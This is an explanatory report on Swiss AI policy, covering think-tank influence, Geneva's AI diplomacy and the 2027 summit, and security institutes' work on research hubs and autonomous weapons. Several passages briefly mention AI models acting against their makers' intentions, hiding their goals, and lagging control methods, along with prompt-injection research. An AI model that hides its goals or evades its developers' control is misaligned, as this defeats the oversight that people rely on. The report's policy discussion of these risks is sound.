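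| Transparency, protection from discrimination, effective supervision | All three are topics of the draft bill |
| Public registers and impact assessments for AI used by the state | Risk assessment is a topic of the bill; registers are not listed separately |
| Bans on especially dangerous uses, such as biometric mass surveillance in public | Not listed as a topic of the bill |
| Clear liability, perhaps with a reversed burden of proof or a right for associations to sue | Not listed as a topic of the bill |

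The last demand could greatly help a loan applicant whom a bank's software has unfairly rejected. If the law reversed the burden of proof, the bank would have to show that its software had treated her fairly. If associations could sue, an organisation such as AlgorithmWatch CH could bring a case on behalf of many customers at once. Business groups have obvious reasons to oppose both changes.

The document calls for people to keep ultimate control over automated systems and for investment in research on trustworthy AI. It does not deal specifically with the most capable models, and nothing in it suggests that one of the signatories had a donor worried about human extinction.

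All five organisations sent someone to the government's working conference on the AI bill in October 2025. The participant list, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, has about 65 names, including six members of parliament and representatives of Google, Microsoft, UBS and economiesuisse. The conference's nine discussion topics included "red lines", supervision, transparency and discrimination, so participants could at least argue for bans there. Inviting David Marti made sense because he had written about the convention that the bill is meant to implement.

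### Brussels and the OECD

In Brussels, Pour Demain focuses on general-purpose AI models. Farrell's best-known work there is the guide to the EU's Code of Practice, written with Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute hosts the guide on its AI Act website, whose newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers.

A guide like this can affect how people understand the rules, though it doesn't change them. A small company without a lawyer in Brussels may well read the guide before the law. In the guide, Farrell and Emborg also report that academics, nonprofits and some of the experts who drafted the code thought the EU's AI Office needed nearly three times as many staff in the units concerned as it had in mid-2025. Without the extra staff, the office could receive safety reports from the largest developers and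 have nobody free to check them. The guide estimates that 11 companies worldwide have models above the computing threshold for systemic risk.

Pour Demain also has people in two expert groups at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and recommends policies. Marti is in the group on AI risk and accountability, and Farrell is in the one on AI incidents. The second group fits the think tank's earlier work, since countries can hardly compare AI failures until they agree on what to count. The OECD classes Marti as a business representative and Farrell as civil society, though both work for the same nonprofit. As members, they can comment on drafts, along with many other experts. The OECD's recommendations do not bind its member countries.

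### Following three proposals

The best evidence that a think tank influenced policy would be distinctive wording that appears first in its own proposal and later in an official text. The passage of a law it supports is not enough to prove influence. A citation by officials shows that they read its work. A meeting or a seat at a conference shows only that it had a chance to persuade them, and its own claim of success is even weaker evidence.

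The monitoring plan's history is documented in the most detail. In *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council (not the David Marti who works for Pour Demain), lists motions and questions on AI that members of parliament had filed by spring 2023. One is a motion by Meret Schneider, a Green, asking the government to fund a programme to monitor and anticipate progress in AI. That is close to what Pour Demain wanted, but Schneider filed it on 17 March 2022, about three months before the workshop. Reatch and Pour Demain themselves mention that the first motions on monitoring had already been filed. The white paper therefore can't have inspired Schneider's motion, although Pour Demain could have spoken to her earlier.

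A second request from Schneider fits better. On 17 June 2022, at the end of the same parliamentary session as the workshop, she asked how the government could follow AI beyond its own administration, giving medical diagnosis and power cuts as examples. She also asked whether the National Cyber Security Centre could do more to monitor AI incidents. The white paper raises the same point about the administration and mentions the same two sectors. But Schneider was already pursuing the subject, so she may have thought of the request without the workshop.

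In March 2023 two more members asked about those sectors. Niklaus Gugger of the Evangelical People's Party asked which laws allow the authorities to check AI in healthcare. Eight days later Gerhard Andrey, a Green, asked how the energy authorities keep track of the AI systems in use. The fact that two politicians from different parties chose Pour Demain's two sectors so close together suggests they may have had a shared briefing. But AI had become an obvious topic after ChatGPT came out the previous November, and Marti lists three other requests on AI from the same month, on chatbots, disinformation and gaps in the law.

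The practical result was small in any case. By spring 2023 the National Council had not debated Schneider's motion. Three years later, still no authority was responsible for recording AI failures other than cyberattacks.

Andrey's 2026 proposal for independent tests of AI models would also help with the shortage of evaluations that the 2023 study described. He had asked about AI in energy years earlier and attended the same working conference as David Marti, so he may well know Pour Demain's work. But as a technology entrepreneur, he could easily have reached the same conclusion alone.

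The joint demands are unlikely to have had a direct effect, though they look more successful because the government decided against copying the AI Act and is drafting rules on several of the topics in the document. The Federal Council ordered its review of the options in November 2023, and the demands are dated the last day of that month. Parliament had also been discussing some of the ideas for years. In December 2021, Marionna Schlatter, a Green, asked for a public register of the algorithms used by the federal administration.

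The AI Convention already requires measures on most of the topics, which is a simpler explanation for why they were chosen. Business associations also opposed copying the AI Act. The more distinctive demands, such as letting associations sue, would be better evidence of influence if they made it into the bill, but they are not on the list of topics so far. The demands may have helped the five organisations get invited to the working conference, but officials also invited most of the other interested groups.

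The EU's Code of Practice is the hardest case to judge. Each participating organisation could send one representative to each of four working groups, and civil society had a separate workshop. Many participants wanted similar things, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, so finding one of these in the three drafts or the final code would not show who put it there. To trace a phrase to Pour Demain, someone would have to find unusual wording in its submission that appears in the next draft but not in the previous draft or other submissions.

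For all three proposals, the best evidence of influence is therefore access, plus some overlap in subject and timing. Pour Demain may still have had an effect that went unrecorded, since civil servants don't usually credit workshops in the text of a law, and politicians like to present ideas as their own. The Swiss consultation in 2027 will be a better test, because the government publishes the submissions. If Pour Demain proposes specific wording that was not in the draft and the government adds it before sending the bill to parliament, the connection will be much easier to see.

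### Foreign money, few members, distant risks

Critics can fairly object that a wealthy Estonian is paying for political advocacy in Switzerland. Tallinn's interests are also not purely charitable, since he was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies that must follow the EU rules that Pour Demain works on. The grant is for general support, so it isn't tied to a particular position, but an organisation hoping for another grant knows roughly what its donor cares about.

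Corporate involvement on the other side weakens this objection. Google and Microsoft also attended the working conference, Salesforce supports the parliamentary group on AI, and all three have a more direct financial interest in the result than Tallinn does. The grant is also public, including the fact that no track of advisers wanted to fund it. Critics can reasonably ask Pour Demain to be equally open about all its income, and they should ask the same of the companies.

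Pour Demain also doesn't speak for a large membership. The trade union Syndicom, which also attended the conference, can say that it represents workers whose jobs AI may change. A think tank has to rely on being right and on knowing things that officials don't. The interviews with 38 organisations helped make up for the lack of a large membership, because they gave Pour Demain something to report besides its own opinions. The 2023 alliance helped less, because the four other organisations in it were also small.

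Pour Demain's Swiss white paper and study are about hospitals and power supply, and the joint demands are mostly about people's rights, so the criticism that it worries about distant risks doesn't fit its Swiss work well. The criticism fits its work in Brussels somewhat better, because the strictest part of the Code of Practice is about preventing disasters that have not happened. But the models the code covers are already on the market, and a regulator can't wait for the first AI-assisted biological attack before deciding whether developers should test for that risk.

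### Pour Demain and AlgorithmWatch CH

AlgorithmWatch CH is the obvious comparison. It dates from 2020 and belongs to a nonprofit with offices in Zurich and Berlin. In its paper on Swiss AI policy, AlgorithmWatch CH (2024) starts from fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability. When the government announced its plans in 2025, AlgorithmWatch called them a step in the right direction but "timid", as Swissinfo reported, and wanted faster action on people's rights and the environment.

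Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. AlgorithmWatch CH would probably first ask whether the software makes women or immigrants wait longer, and whether patients can find out and complain. Pour Demain would probably first ask whether anyone has tested it independently, who is liable if it fails, and how the hospital would cope if that happened on a busy night. One good assessment could answer all these questions, which is why the two organisations could sign the same demands.

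They have less in common on the most capable models. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations would not protect a patient whom a small, badly designed program sends to the back of the queue. Nor would a ban on discrimination stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, since the victims could be anyone. Switzerland could adopt both kinds of rule, but officials and members of parliament have limited time for AI, and the draft bill's topics are much closer to AlgorithmWatch CH's priorities. If Pour Demain wants Swiss law to cover severe risks from frontier models, it will have to ask for rules that the joint demands left out.

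## Why does AI diplomacy gather in Geneva, and what does Switzerland gain from it?

Governments regularly discuss the most capable AI models in Geneva, although the plans for the Swiss AI bill barely cover such models. They meet there mainly because their diplomats and several UN agencies already work in the city. Switzerland gains attention and contacts from these meetings, but other governments usually decide the outcomes. It will have more influence than usual in June 2027, when it hosts the fifth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain.

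### What the city offers

Most countries keep a permanent mission in Geneva, which is roughly an embassy to the UN and other international organisations. One diplomat there may cover telecommunications, trade and AI. In the week of 6 July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on Monday and Tuesday, the ITU held its AI for Good summit from Tuesday to Friday, and a yearly UN forum on digital development ran all week. A mission with two people working on digital policy could follow parts of all three without anyone having to travel to Geneva.

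The city also has specialists whom diplomats can consult. Besides the standards bodies ITU and ISO, Fondation pour Genève (2026) lists the International Committee of the Red Cross, which studies AI in weapons, and GESDA, which tries to anticipate scientific advances. Governments also hold their talks on autonomous weapons there. In *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), his speech opening the ITU's event, Albert Rösti said that nowhere else has such a concentration of international organisations, scientists, humanitarian groups and diplomats. As a host, he had an interest in saying so, but few cities could seriously dispute the claim.

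Geneva could lose some of its role in AI diplomacy. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss environment and foreign affairs departments, warns that UN headquarters wants to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, to New York. Gulf states and some European countries are trying to attract international organisations, and American policy is shrinking the UN's offices. The Swiss government has approved 269 million francs to strengthen Geneva's international role, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). The government sees the AI summit as another way to protect that role.

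### The first Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and planned one session for Geneva and one for New York. All 193 member states could attend. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions more than 170 countries, a figure also cited at the opening. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, however, counts delegations from 163. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

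UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods for evaluating their risks, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test any system that children can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person.

Governments disagreed about how far international AI rules should go. Austria's representative, Alexander Pröll, called for a binding international framework (APA-OTS, *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein*, 2026). Rösti said that week that international AI governance was good if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026).

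At the Dialogue, Rösti said that governance must put people at the centre and asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Such a process includes companies, researchers and nonprofits alongside governments. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, made a similar request in a joint statement, asking for an inclusive process based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The two Swiss positions differ from Austria's but don't contradict each other, because a country can want both broad participation and few rules.

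The Dialogue did not end with a joint declaration. Its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead, and the organisers set up an online platform where governments and others can list existing projects and look for partners. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the summary's four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI has great promise, but its benefits need weighing against its risks.
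- Countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills, and closing the gaps takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, and children need particular protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept all four, and none of them deals specifically with testing the most capable models.

While preparing for the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. A health ministry with nobody who can evaluate a diagnostic program has good reason to want trained staff before a global test for frontier models.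 The two aims overlap, though, because a country without the capacity to test a model has to trust the company selling it.

### How the scientific panel feeds in

The resolution that created the Dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

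The panel presented its first report on 6 July. It warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*. This covers both misuse and models that act against their makers' intentions, so the concerns of AI safety researchers have at least reached an official UN document. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for reliably controlling the agents lagged behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

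The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs think that doing so would politicise the evidence. If next year's report found that no existing test can reliably show whether a model is hiding its goals, the panel would not recommend a response. Governments at the New York session could then agree that developers should let outsiders examine their models, or they could note the finding and take no action.

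They will at least have a formal occasion to respond. A co-chair said in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the panel's report and the Geneva summary will form the basis for "common understandings" that member states can adopt in 2027. But the panel has a three-year term, and the Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the panel could still be producing evidence after the forum meant to discuss it has closed.

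### AI for Good

AI for Good is older and more practical. The ITU has run it since 2017, with dozens of other UN agencies as partners and Switzerland as co-host. It is part trade fair and part conference, and shows uses of AI in fields such as medicine and disaster relief. The 2026 event drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

Its most visible result was the AI for Good Global Commission, which was launched a few days earlier and first met on 8 July. The commission has about 44 members, including the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is worthwhile but has little to do with preventing harm from advanced models. The commission also gives executives regular access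 to leaders whose governments may later have to regulate their companies.

A workshop on the same day was more relevant to safety. It covered how to test and benchmark AI systems and built on the work of an ITU standards group. A Chinese state research academy used the summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating large models. The programme also covered the security of AI agents, the subject of ETH Zurich's work on prompt injection. Standards work is slow and gets little publicity, but it can give engineers in different countries a common way to measure a problem.

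### What a host controls

Switzerland hosted the Global Dialogue but did not run it. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution behind it, and the ITU and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, coordinated the secretariat. Switzerland helped the ITU organise a preparatory consultation in Geneva, and the EU thanked both in EEAS's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Such work earns goodwill and lets Swiss diplomats hear other countries' positions early, but it did not give them control over the summary.

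| | Global Dialogue | AI for Good | Geneva AI Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | UN General Assembly | ITU | Successive host governments |
| Swiss role | Host in 2026 | Co-host | Host and organiser in 2027 |
| Who leads the talks | Co-chairs from two other countries | ITU | Switzerland |
| Main result so far | Summary and partnership platform | Global Commission | None yet |
| Next meeting | New York, 3–4 May 2027 | Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |

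The summit series is different because no permanent organisation runs it. The host picks the theme and priorities, so they can change from one host to the next.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain named the first meeting, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted to draw attention to the risks of rapidly advancing AI. A smaller follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024 still dealt with those risks.

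The subject changed in February 2025, when France held the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to UVEK and EDA, the summit focused on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as a centre of technology. Governments competed to promise investments in the hundreds of billions, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said his government would do whatever it took to keep its lead. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

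Competition between the United States and China explains part of this change, since a government that believes it is in a race is less willing to discuss slowing down. The hosts' own interests also contribute, because a summit costs millions and they can justify that expense at home more easily by pointing to new investment than to a disaster that didn't happen.

While in Paris, Rösti publicly proposed a Swiss summit and suggested 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. India hosted that year instead and, as host, had the main say in choosing the next one. Swiss officials had been in contact with Indian officials since December 2024 and helped lead one of India's working groups. They also budgeted 130,000 francs for events, a stand and travel to win the 2027 summit. Other countries wanted it too, but President Guy Parmelin secured it for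 Geneva when he met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 19 February 2026.

### The summit in June 2027

The Geneva AI Summit will take place at Palexpo, the exhibition centre by the airport, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, which are using AI to drive prosperity and progress for all and promoting its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

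The physicist Fabiola Gianotti is the government's delegate for the summit. Her task is to shape its direction, bring in prominent participants and suggest possible results. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the edge of Geneva, so she has led a large international organisation that depends on governments sharing costs and research, though she is not an AI specialist.

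The main event will cost around 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Britain spent about 43 million on the Bletchley Park summit. Switzerland saves money by inviting ministers rather than heads of government, who would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. It also planned the summit for the same week as AI for Good, when many likely participants will already be in Geneva. The draft budget from December 2025 came to about 5.4 million francs, including a reserve.

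| Selected items in the draft budget | Francs |
|---|---|
| Hire of Palexpo and its services | 1,000,000 |
| Security, including cybersecurity | 600,000 |
| Communication and branding | 575,000 |
| Lunches and coffee for about 2,200 people | 375,000 |
| Preparatory meetings of about five working groups | 85,000 |

The working groups are supposed to prepare any declarations or agreements, but the budget for their meetings is less than a quarter of the catering budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because negotiating mostly takes officials' time, which isn't budgeted separately. Still, the plan would fund a well-run event whether or not the participants reached an agreement.

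Sponsors cover part of the cost. The government says their money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. But the sponsorship terms in the internal papers offer companies that pay 250,000 francs or more a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner with VIPs. A place on a panel does not let a company write the summit's declaration, and the government may have tightened the terms since. If it hasn't, a nonprofit critical of the sponsors could fairly ask how to get a place on a panel without paying.

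One cheaper way to get involved is the "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events before the summit. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part, and organisers can announce events on the summit's website. The business association digitalswitzerland held one in Bern in September. It also plans a side event at the summit, with the working title "Swiss/Global Hub for Trustworthy AI", according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

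### How much room is there for safety?

Safety shares the second priority with trust and responsibility. The official wording is about safe *use*, such as a hospital checking a diagnostic program before relying on it. Neither priority mentions whether developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them. The government has left the framework open to new developments, so the organisers could still add this question.

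International law has become less prominent in the public plans. In the 2025 papers, UVEK and EDA listed AI "in the service of international law" as an aim and cited Geneva's history as the home of the Geneva Conventions. They also mentioned discriminatory systems, opaque decisions and the unequal distribution of computing power. The two priorities announced in August 2026 do not include international law by name, although work on trustworthy AI could cover it.

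At the September event in Bern, Rösti said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, Netzwoche reported. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI Convention, puts more weight on diplomacy. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), he names three main goals: contributing to international AI governance, strengthening Geneva, and presenting Switzerland as a centre of innovation. Switzerland could achieve the last two even if governments reached no agreement.

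Schneider also says that Switzerland will concentrate on topics where the broadest consensus looks possible. This is realistic for a small country that can't impose anything, but it gives the most reluctant large power much influence over which topics are chosen. A binding treaty on frontier models would not have enough support to be included. The Swiss government already opposes a parliamentary motion for one, though in October it backed another motion that would put global AI risks at the centre of the summit.

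Governments might agree on a modest safety measure, such as a common form for reporting serious AI failures or a way for their testing institutes to compare results. Neither would require a country to give up its lead. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts largely agreed that the world needs more independent evaluation of AI, and the Chinese academy's invitation in July was broadly in line with that view. An agreement would require a working group with a narrow task well before June, and the organisers have not yet announced one.

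### The Simon Institute

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021, tries to prepare diplomats for such negotiations. It first worked on global catastrophic risks and narrowed its work to AI in 2023.

The institute trains diplomats who have to assess technical proposals quickly while also covering subjects such as trade and health. If a draft text would apply special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, for example, a diplomat has to tell the capital within days whether the rules would affect any company at home and whether developers could get round the threshold. The institute has run a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It has also demonstrated AI systems live and held workshops for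 people negotiating the design of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

The institute's research serves the same audience. It wrote what Digital Watch calls the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, and worked with the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that can escalate. It responded to successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. In 2025 it published recommendations on how to design the two new bodies.

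Both bodies now exist, but this does not show that the institute shaped them. Governments had agreed in the compact to create them, and many organisations sent advice. As with Pour Demain, there is evidence of good access and timely work on the right subject. Training may have more effect than submissions, because a diplomat who understands a proposal can argue about it in later meetings, but that effect is even harder to trace.

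In April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $1,461,194 for the institute's general support, according to the grant description reproduced on a third-party site (Longterm Wiki, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*). This was in addition to the grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funders are particularly concerned about extreme risks from AI.

Poorer countries often can't pay for such training, so the grants help their diplomats. But they also let a few wealthy donors help decide what those diplomats hear about first. A delegate from a country with little computing power may care more about access than about losing control of a frontier model. The institute's briefings cover benefit-sharing, which partly answers this concern. Missions would be in an even stronger position if the UN or the Swiss government paid for some of the courses.

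### Is talk without binding results worth hosting?

Sceptics have several reasons to doubt Geneva's influence on AI. UN staff demonstrated there in May 2025 against deep funding cuts, and an organisation that is losing employees will struggle to follow up on new initiatives. To speak at the Global Dialogue, the United States sent only a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The two leading AI powers are also building their own groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI with 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai. If the countries that build the most capable models negotiate elsewhere, a summary from Geneva will have little effect.

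Defenders reply that small states gain most from an open forum because they have few alternatives. Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, recalled Guterres telling him that not long ago more than 100 countries had no part in international work on AI. El Salvador co-chaired a UN Dialogue with 163 delegations, but it would be unlikely to chair a meeting of the leading AI powers.

A seat lets a country speak but gives it no power over a developer. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued at the Dialogue that countries needn't wait for all 193 to agree. She cited India, which had refused to accept an app that undressed women in photographs. The company soon disabled the feature. But India has more than 1.4 billion people, and a company loses little by ignoring El Salvador. Small states would have to act together to have a similar effect, and an open forum is one of the few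 places where they can arrange that.

Non-binding work can also influence law. The Bletchley Park summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio that no government has to follow. It sorts the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. They spoke anonymously, and using the same risk categories does not mean that countries agree on limits. Even so, a British summit seems to have affected how China classifies AI risks, although Britain had no power to require this.

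This is the most encouraging precedent for Switzerland, and it came from a summit with safety in its name. A successful trade show in Geneva would bring the country contacts and perhaps some investment. To influence how other governments deal with AI, the Swiss organisers need to produce something that officials elsewhere will still want to use after the event, such as a test method or a reporting form.

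## What do Swiss security policy institutes say about AI?

Since at least 2019, Swiss security policy institutes have argued that a neutral country could help rival powers cooperate on AI. Their researchers have proposed an international laboratory and a UN scientific panel, and one institute has brought together experts from the nuclear powers. The UN now has a panel, but nobody has built the laboratory. Talks on autonomous weapons are a good test of the argument. Swiss diplomats had prominent roles when governments met in Geneva in November 2026, but the meeting produced a weak result.

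### Three institutes

The Center for Security Studies (CSS) belongs to ETH Zurich. It does academic research and also works for the federal government under contract.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) trains diplomats, officials and military officers. One of its recent papers, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), describes it as a foundation supported by the Swiss government and governed by 55 member states.

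The think tank foraus works on Swiss foreign policy and relies largely on volunteers. Membership fees, donations and project grants pay for a small staff.

All three have some interest in a bigger role for Swiss diplomacy. The CSS and the GCSP receive federal money, and a foreign policy think tank would have less to write about if Switzerland were less active in diplomacy. Their proposals may still be right, but when a Swiss institute concludes that Switzerland is the ideal host, readers have reason to ask which other countries could serve as host.

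### A neutral research hub

In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (2019), Fischer and Wenger, who both worked at the CSS, proposed that Switzerland host an international centre for basic AI research. They worried that governments increasingly saw AI as a contest between great powers, and that a few powerful actors were racing to use an immature technology. In the original version, they wrote that the hub would be committed to the "responsible, inclusive, and peaceful" development of AI. They thought Switzerland suited the role because it was politically neutral and already strong in AI.

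A hub could reduce the danger of a race if researchers from rival countries worked on the same problems and published what they found. Each government would then know more about what the others could do and have less reason to assume the worst.

The obvious model is CERN, and "CERN for AI" has since become a popular slogan, though people mean different things by it. In 2020 the European Commission wanted a "lighthouse" research centre because it feared that Europe's scattered laboratories were too small to compete, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* (2020). Some scientists doubted that a single organisation could tackle all of AI's problems.

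A later plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would give a European centre 35 billion euros over three years for computing. That is roughly four times as much per year as the Swiss parliament has authorised for the ETH Domain. The plan includes several levels of security, money from screened private companies, and partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the EU. Switzerland might well qualify, but China presumably would not. Fischer and Wenger wanted to make competition between powers less dangerous, whereas both of these later plans are partly meant to help Europe compete.

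### Is AI enough like particle physics?

CERN works partly because its results are hard to exploit. Its measurement of the Higgs boson's mass, for example, had no commercial or military use. CERN's founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results available. Member states can accept those terms because they give up very little.

Basic AI research is different because its results can have direct commercial and military uses. If a hub discovered how to train a language model with half the usual computing power, a company could save millions with the method within weeks, and an army could use it to train a model that picks targets. Governments would then want to know who had access before publication, and some would keep their best researchers at home. The Centre for Future Generations' security levels are a sensible response, but a laboratory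 that keeps some of its work secret can't reassure rivals in the way an open one might.

The reason for sharing costs is also weaker in AI than in particle physics. No European country would have built CERN's largest collider alone, so physicists had to share it. AI companies build their own data centres and pay researchers more than any public laboratory could.

The analogy works better for some kinds of safety research. Rival countries could all use a better way to check whether a model is hiding its goals, and none would lose much if the others had it too. But a study of attacks can help attackers, which is why the ETH Zurich researchers who built an agent to identify pseudonymous users withheld it. A hub for tests and defences would still be much easier to agree on and far cheaper than one for all basic AI research.

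Switzerland has not created the hub that Fischer and Wenger described. The closest thing is the International Computation and AI Network, which the foreign ministry launched with ETH Zurich, EPFL and other partners in January 2024 to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers. Like the proposed hub, it is meant to promote science diplomacy and inclusion, but it provides computing time and doesn't bring American and Chinese researchers into one laboratory. Apertus is open to everyone, but it is a national project.

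### A climate panel for AI

The think tank foraus (2019) proposed an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The new body would belong to the UN and would have to report regularly. It would have three main working groups, and governments would nominate its scientists. It would decide by qualified majority, so no single government could block a report. Foraus suggested that Switzerland either build on a Franco-Canadian plan for a Global Partnership on AI or start something new with the UN's Geneva office.

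The UN's scientific panel on AI is much like the one foraus had in mind, but its members serve in a personal capacity, so governments have less control over them. This is probably an improvement, since a scientist who owes a seat to a government may hesitate to criticise that country's companies.

The resemblance is poor evidence that foraus influenced the UN, because France and Canada had already put forward a similar idea.

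Under both designs, the panel would also have trouble getting evidence, a problem the climate panel mostly avoids because climate scientists publish their measurements. The companies that train the most capable AI models hold much of the evidence about them privately, and even a panel with the best voting rules can't review test results that a company doesn't share.

### Military AI and nuclear stability

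The GCSP works more directly on war. From 2022 to 2024 it ran a dialogue on global catastrophic risks with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, for experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) says the dialogue focused on AI in the systems that warn leaders of a nuclear attack, advise them and carry their orders. The dialogue involved four in-person meetings, several online conferences and separate consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors.

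AI systems that warn of nuclear attack matter for strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the warning software raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms for one real attack. The software would be right on almost every day, but about 99% of its alarms would be false, and a president might have only minutes to judge whether one was real. The same software could make leaders safer if it caught errors that tired officers missed, so it matters how leaders use it.

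Experts from rival countries can discuss such details more freely than their governments can. To their credit, the organisers kept the dialogue going through the first years of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. An outsider would struggle to find out whether any of the five changed its procedures because of the dialogue.

The GCSP has since turned to AI agents. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, published in April, Rickli and Knappe (2026) examine what happens when armed forces delegate more tasks to agents. They say that agents are bound to change both civilian and military work, but warn against hype and call them "rather limited in their effectiveness". That description is out of date for software work, where agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The warning still makes sense for war, because an enemy will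 try to deceive the agent and a commander can't simply rerun a failed attack.

Cummings' paper compares weapons with self-driving cars. The cars have provided many millions of kilometres of experience with AI in a messy public environment, which armies lack. But a car that can't interpret its surroundings can often stop and wait for help, while a missile in flight may have no equally safe option.

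Jean-Marc Rickli, the GCSP's head of global and emerging risks, sits on the board that advises the chief of the Swiss armed forces on digitalisation, according to Rickli and Knappe. This gives him a regular chance to present the centre's ideas to the army.

### How the weapons talks work

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. It has five so far, the newest from 2003, and supporters want a sixth on autonomous weapons. A group of experts has worked on the subject since 2014.

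In September 2026 the parties agreed to define autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to *Killerroboter* (2026) in the Swiss weekly WOZ. This definition leaves out much of military AI. At the start of its attack on Iran, the United States used AI to help select about a thousand targets in 24 hours, WOZ reports. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The US military has not published its investigation, so it is unclear what part AI played in the mistake. If people approved each strike, even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

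A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Several teams working at once would have had longer for each, but at that pace a human signature alone doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the target properly.

### The Swiss and Red Cross positions

Switzerland was cautious at first about banning autonomous weapons. In 2017 the Federal Council rejected calls for an international ban, saying it first had to clarify which kinds of autonomy were acceptable, Swissinfo reported. That year it presented a "compliance-based approach", under which autonomous weapons had to comply with existing international law. In a blog post, foraus objected that the laws of war date from a time when AI was science fiction and do not cover a robot that commits war crimes on its own.

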